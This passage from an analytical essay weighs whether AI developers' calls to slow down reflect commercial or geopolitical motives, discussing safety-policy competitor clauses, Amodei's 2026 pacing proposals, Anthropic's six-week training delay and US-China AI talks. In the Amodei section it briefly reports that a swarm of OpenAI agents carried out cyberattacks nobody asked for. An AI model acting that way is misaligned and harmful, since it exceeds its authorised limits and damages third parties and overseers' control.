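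The emails also give some context for Altman's reported pitch to US intelligence officials that year about a Chinese Manhattan Project. He had some grounds for concern, because the Chinese plan was public and his colleagues were worried about it. But the plan wasn't a secret crash program to build AGI. He was also asking the officials for money, so he had as much reason to exaggerate in that private meeting as any witness at a public hearing.

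In October 2024, while raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI asked investors not to back five competitors, according to Reuters. They were Anthropic, xAI, the search company Perplexity, the business software company Glean, and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had co-founded. Altman later said under oath that there was no general ban, but that investors who made active investments in competitors would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information.

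The list is strong evidence that OpenAI was competing with these companies for capital. If it had cared only about America staying ahead, it should have been happy for investors to fund Anthropic and xAI too. OpenAI was trying to keep money from other American developers only three months after Altman's Washington Post article on democratic and authoritarian AI.

The absence of Chinese companies from the list means much less. American funds had largely stopped investing in Chinese AI, and the Treasury was about to restrict such investments by law. DeepSeek wasn't seeking money from those funds either. OpenAI therefore had no need to ask investors to avoid Chinese companies, even if it feared China as well as Anthropic.

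### Palantir and war with China

In February 2025, a week after DeepSeek's success sent technology shares down, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts on a call that America was "at war with China" and in an AI arms race. Palantir makes data analysis software and isn't a frontier developer, but Sankar's remark is a hard case for any rule of trusting what companies tell investors. Under such a rule, the remark would be strong evidence of a geopolitical motive, because he made it to people who care about profit.

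Palantir's largest customers are governments, which provided about $1.6 billion of its $2.9 billion in revenue in 2024. The American military and intelligence agencies were among the most important. An arms race with China would probably lead them to buy more software, so analysts could hear Sankar's warning as a forecast of higher demand.

How much security talk reveals about a company's motives depends on who its customers are. To use invented figures, suppose that among companies that sell only to consumers, 2% of the mainly commercial ones and 14% of the mainly geopolitical ones would tell investors they were at war with China. The remark would then favor a geopolitical motive by 7 to 1. If the figures for military contractors were 50% and 70%, the same remark would favor it by only 1.4 to 1. SpaceX falls between these cases because it sells launches and AI to the government and internet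 service to millions of households.

In its 2020 prospectus, Palantir told investors that it didn't consider sales to the Chinese Communist Party because working with the party would be inconsistent with its mission, and that this could limit its growth. Passages that favor a geopolitical motive are rare, and this one comes close. But Palantir probably gave up little. Beijing was unlikely to buy software from a company partly financed by the CIA's venture fund, and Palantir could have lost its U.S. government contracts if it had made such a sale.

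Sankar may well mean what he says. In June 2025 he joined the Army Reserve as a lieutenant colonel, along with executives from Meta and OpenAI, which is a larger commitment than a sales pitch usually involves. But the appointment also brought him closer to the Army, an important Palantir customer, and one executive's convictions don't establish why the company acts. Better evidence of a geopolitical motive would be Palantir campaigning for a defense program that it expected a competitor to win.

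## What companies say would have to happen before they slow down

Companies in the race also talk about slowing down, usually on the condition that someone else changes their behavior first. This indicator is who that someone is. A developer that would slow down if other American companies agreed is probably worried about losing customers to them. One that would slow down only if China agreed, or if something held China back, is more likely to be worried about national power. A developer that says it would slow down "if any other developer does" could have either motive.

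The same condition can mean different things depending on how much of the industry would slow down. If one American company slows down alone, its American rivals carry on and the United States stays ahead. A company that cared only about which country leads could therefore slow down alone with little harm to its goal, unless it was the only American company ahead of China. Competition with China is a much better reason to oppose a rule that slows every American developer at once than to refuse to slow down alone.

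| Who would slow down | What a purely commercial company would want first | What a purely geopolitical company would want first |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Its competitors slow down too, wherever they are | Nothing, if another American company stays ahead of China |
| All American companies | Chinese competitors can't take their customers | China agrees, or is too far behind to catch up |

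Safety concerns complicate this, because a company that wants to prevent a disaster may think its own restraint is pointless if a reckless competitor carries on. It would also set a condition for slowing down, and that condition would apply equally to competitors in Beijing and San Francisco.

### Competitor clauses in safety policies

The most formal conditions are competitor clauses, passages in a company's safety policy that let it relax a safeguard because of what other developers do. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that lets the company adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

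Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came closest to mentioning nationality. It allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a "rogue state" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A later version replaced this with a broader clause covering any other developer that had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

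In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Google's adoption of them may depend on whether organizations "across the field" adopt similar ones.

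| Policy | Trigger | Does nationality matter? | Would a secret Chinese military model count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a risky system | No | Not as written |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Partly | Possibly |
| Anthropic, later version | Another developer nears a dangerous threshold | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others don't adopt similar safeguards | No | Unclear |

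The current wording is weak evidence of either motive. A reckless release by xAI would loosen OpenAI's duties just as much as one by DeepSeek, as one would expect from a company with commercial or safety motives. But a company that feared China might also avoid naming it in a policy written for customers and regulators around the world.

A company with a geopolitical motive should fear a secret military model, yet OpenAI's clause covers only released systems. The simplest explanation may be that OpenAI can't confirm the safeguards on a model it has never seen.

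### Amodei's conditions in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Four days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei gave two reasons, neither involving China: AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

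Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies keep their promises. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what anyone else did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, and take seriously the problem of verifying it.

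Amodei wrote that the steps didn't have to happen strictly in order, so American companies wouldn't have to wait for China before agreeing to slow down. The condition for the second step is therefore mainly domestic. But he also promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He evidently thought his readers would want to protect both.

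Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In his next essay he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, American companies could delay reaching a given capability by at most their lead before China got there first. A year or two is longer than that, so his plan needs China either to agree to slow down or to fall further behind.

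He was more explicit in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the third step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also rejected a complete pause because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe companies can build AI safely. He did not make that promise conditional on China, though Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

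So Amodei gives China as a reason not to stop, and competition at home as a reason companies have to slow down together. This fits a company with both motives better than one with either alone. But these are only Amodei's statements, and some are hard to check. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities America has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Without an answer, a company could always claim that the lead was too small to risk.

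### What Altman and Musk agreed to

Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). If each man had been waiting only for his American rivals to agree in principle, that condition was nearly met within a day.

But companies can agree that the industry should slow down without committing to a date or a limit. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go. Both OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models in November. Neither would have been wise to hold back because of a few supportive posts, since a company that slowed down alone could lose customers to a competitor that had said it would slow down but hadn't.

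Amodei's proposal to slow the race also had commercial appeal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he made it. The leading company has the most to gain from a rule that makes it harder to overtake. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If every developer spent less on training, they would all save money without falling behind one another.

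That explanation works less well for Musk, whose AI division was behind. He might have hoped that a slower race would let him catch up, but a limit on everyone could also have kept him behind. All three could have had selfish reasons to agree, and the same cyberattacks could also have frightened them.

Antitrust law gives companies another reason to make their slowdown conditional. It generally bars American competitors from agreeing to hold back products, because customers would have fewer choices and might pay more. A chief executive who says "we'll slow down once the government lets us coordinate" may be describing a real legal problem. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and argue that companies can hold suitably structured safety talks without an exemption.

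Whichever side is right about the exemption, antitrust law can explain why a company asks for government help before making a deal with its rivals, so that request is weak evidence of a commercial motive. But no antitrust law forbids a company from slowing down by itself, so the law can't explain why a company won't do that.

### The six-week training delay

Anthropic told investors in October that it wouldn't do most of the pacing alone. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company would bring in the outside evaluators on its own, but the other measures had to apply across the industry. This repeats the domestic condition in a document with legal consequences. A company would have to warn investors if it planned to give up its lead, so the statement also reassured them that Anthropic had no such plan.

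Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

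By his figures, six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over China. The delay therefore put Anthropic's commercial position at much greater risk than America's position, since OpenAI could still keep the country ahead. A company with purely geopolitical motives could easily have accepted the delay.

A company with purely commercial motives would have needed a better reason to delay, though it might have had one. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and stolen weights or a misbehaving model would have been a disaster for the share sale. The delay might not have cost much either. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If launching six weeks late cost Anthropic 5% of its revenue for that period (an invented figure), it would lose about $390 million. It could recover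 some of that if the computers reserved for training served paying customers in the meantime.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the announced delay. The estimate is so much shorter than the delay because pretraining is only one stage of the work. Researchers can do other things while they wait for it to start, and other companies carry on.

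This forecast makes the delay look less impressive as a safety measure, but it doesn't show how much money Anthropic gave up. A six-week delay could lose customers even if it hardly changed when AI becomes dangerous. The forecast also covers only the delay, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was taking other costly steps, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety and alignment.

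The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's stated condition wasn't absolute. The company told investors that most pacing had to be industry-wide, then slowed down within weeks without any agreement from OpenAI, Google or China. Mowshowitz had already suspected that the prospectus understated how much Anthropic was willing to give up for safety. But Anthropic may not have considered a six-week delay to be the kind of pacing it meant. It might still refuse a six-month delay, and might give either rival companies or China as its reason.

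The delay also fits the condition TIME had reported in February. Anthropic had the leading public model that November, and its chief executive thought the risks were serious, so by that standard it was supposed to delay.

### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

A verified agreement that ended the Chinese threat would come closest to a decisive test of companies' motives. The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI that autumn, so it is worth checking whether they produced such an agreement.

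During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists this agreement seventh. The White House announced the same agreement but called AI "super intelligence".

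In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in charge. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a summary of the speech, notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

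Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He also said American labs needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent.

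| What might change a company's reason to hurry | What happened |
|---|---|
| A limit on the pace of AI development | No commitment |
| A way to verify such a limit | None announced |
| Less danger from military AI | A promise of human involvement |
| Warning of serious incidents | A channel, with few public details |
| A larger American lead | Tighter chip controls, too recent to judge |

China made no promise that would have allowed a worried American company to relax. The talks therefore weren't the test they might have been.

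No American company seems to have changed its pace because of them, either. OpenAI and Anthropic released their November models in the ten days before the leaders met, but they must have started work on them long before. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after the summit, but Amodei gave other reasons for it, and his argument about China hadn't changed. He welcomed the incident channel in a footnote and continued to call for export controls. Companies with any of the four combinations of motives would probably have behaved this way.

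The talks weaken one argument companies might make, that American developers can't slow down because China refuses to discuss it. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), an official Chinese account from Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard together against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump, by contrast, resisted new limits. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

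Xi didn't offer to slow down, so we can't tell whether he would have. A government that is behind in AI has good reasons to welcome safety talks while avoiding any limit that would keep it behind.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the American lead

The September campaign met with suspicion in China that American companies want everyone to slow down while they are ahead. In *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, published two days after Amodei's essay, TechRadar asked experts why China was calling the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, had questioned Anthropic's motives earlier in the year.

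Others made the opposite complaint, including Leavy (2026), who argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that China would benefit if American companies slowed down. Both views can be right because they assume different things about who slows down.

Suppose American developers would reach some milestone in 12 months at today's pace, and Chinese developers are nine months behind, the middle of Amodei's range. If China's progress doesn't depend on America's, the arrival times would be as follows.

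| Scenario | United States arrives | China arrives | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 months | 21 months | United States, by 9 months |
| Only the United States halves its pace | 24 months | 21 months | China, by 3 months |
| Both halve their pace | 24 months | 42 months | United States, by 18 months |
| United States halves its pace, and chip controls slow China by a third | 24 months | 31.5 months | United States, by 7.5 months |

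The third row shows why the Chinese suspicion is reasonable. If both countries halve their pace, the capability gap stays the same but takes twice as long to close, so Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind for longer. In the last row, the controls slow China down without its agreement, which helps explain why Amodei wants to keep them. The second row shows the outcome Leavy fears.

The second row also treats all of China's progress as homegrown. If much of it comes from American models, the gap would shrink less than the table suggests.

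Amodei's plan would help preserve American dominance, which he openly says he wants, but that may not have been his reason for proposing it. The dangers he cited came from American companies, including his own. He asked those companies to slow down first, and Anthropic delayed its training without asking China for anything in return. Someone who wanted only to hold China back could have called for tighter chip controls and left American companies alone, as many people in Washington do.

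The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown isn't enough, because making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If negotiation failed and China was determined to race, the plan is for American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan treats the Chinese threat as seriously as Amodei does, but China's behavior would determine whether the United States resumes, not whether it pauses. So a company that says it can't pause because of China is also making a judgment about negotiation, which someone equally worried about China might reject.

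### When a condition is a way of saying no

A promise to slow down is cheap if the company doesn't expect to have to keep it. Let q be the chance that the condition is met and C what slowing down would cost. The promise then has an expected cost of

q × C

A promise to slow down if some condition is met costs a company less when the condition is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down would cost $1 billion. If the condition has a 60% chance of being met, the promise costs $600 million on average. If the chance is 2%, it costs $20 million, which a company might willingly pay for a reputation for caution. Conditions about China are especially suspect because an agreement between rival governments is unlikely, takes years and doesn't depend on the company, so an executive who never intended to slow down could safely promise to do so if China does.

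An outsider can't see how likely a company thinks its condition is to be met, but can see whether the company tries to make it more likely. Amodei has done a fair amount to bring about his domestic condition. In November he outlined principles for a law that would require tests and outside evaluators, limit how far AI could take over its own development, and regulate the pace of frontier development. Such limits would also bind Anthropic, which told investors that using AI to build better AI was essential to its business. But a law that also bound its American rivals would hurt its business much less than adopting the limits alone.

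Amodei has done less to meet the condition concerning China, and may have made it harder to meet. A freelance policy adviser complained in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that Beijing was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a "grave danger". Amodei also told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). These remarks suggest that he may not be trying to arrange a deal.

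He may instead think that China will agree only under pressure, in which case the chip controls are part of the negotiation. He also has far more influence in Washington than in Beijing, so it makes sense for him to work on the condition he can affect.
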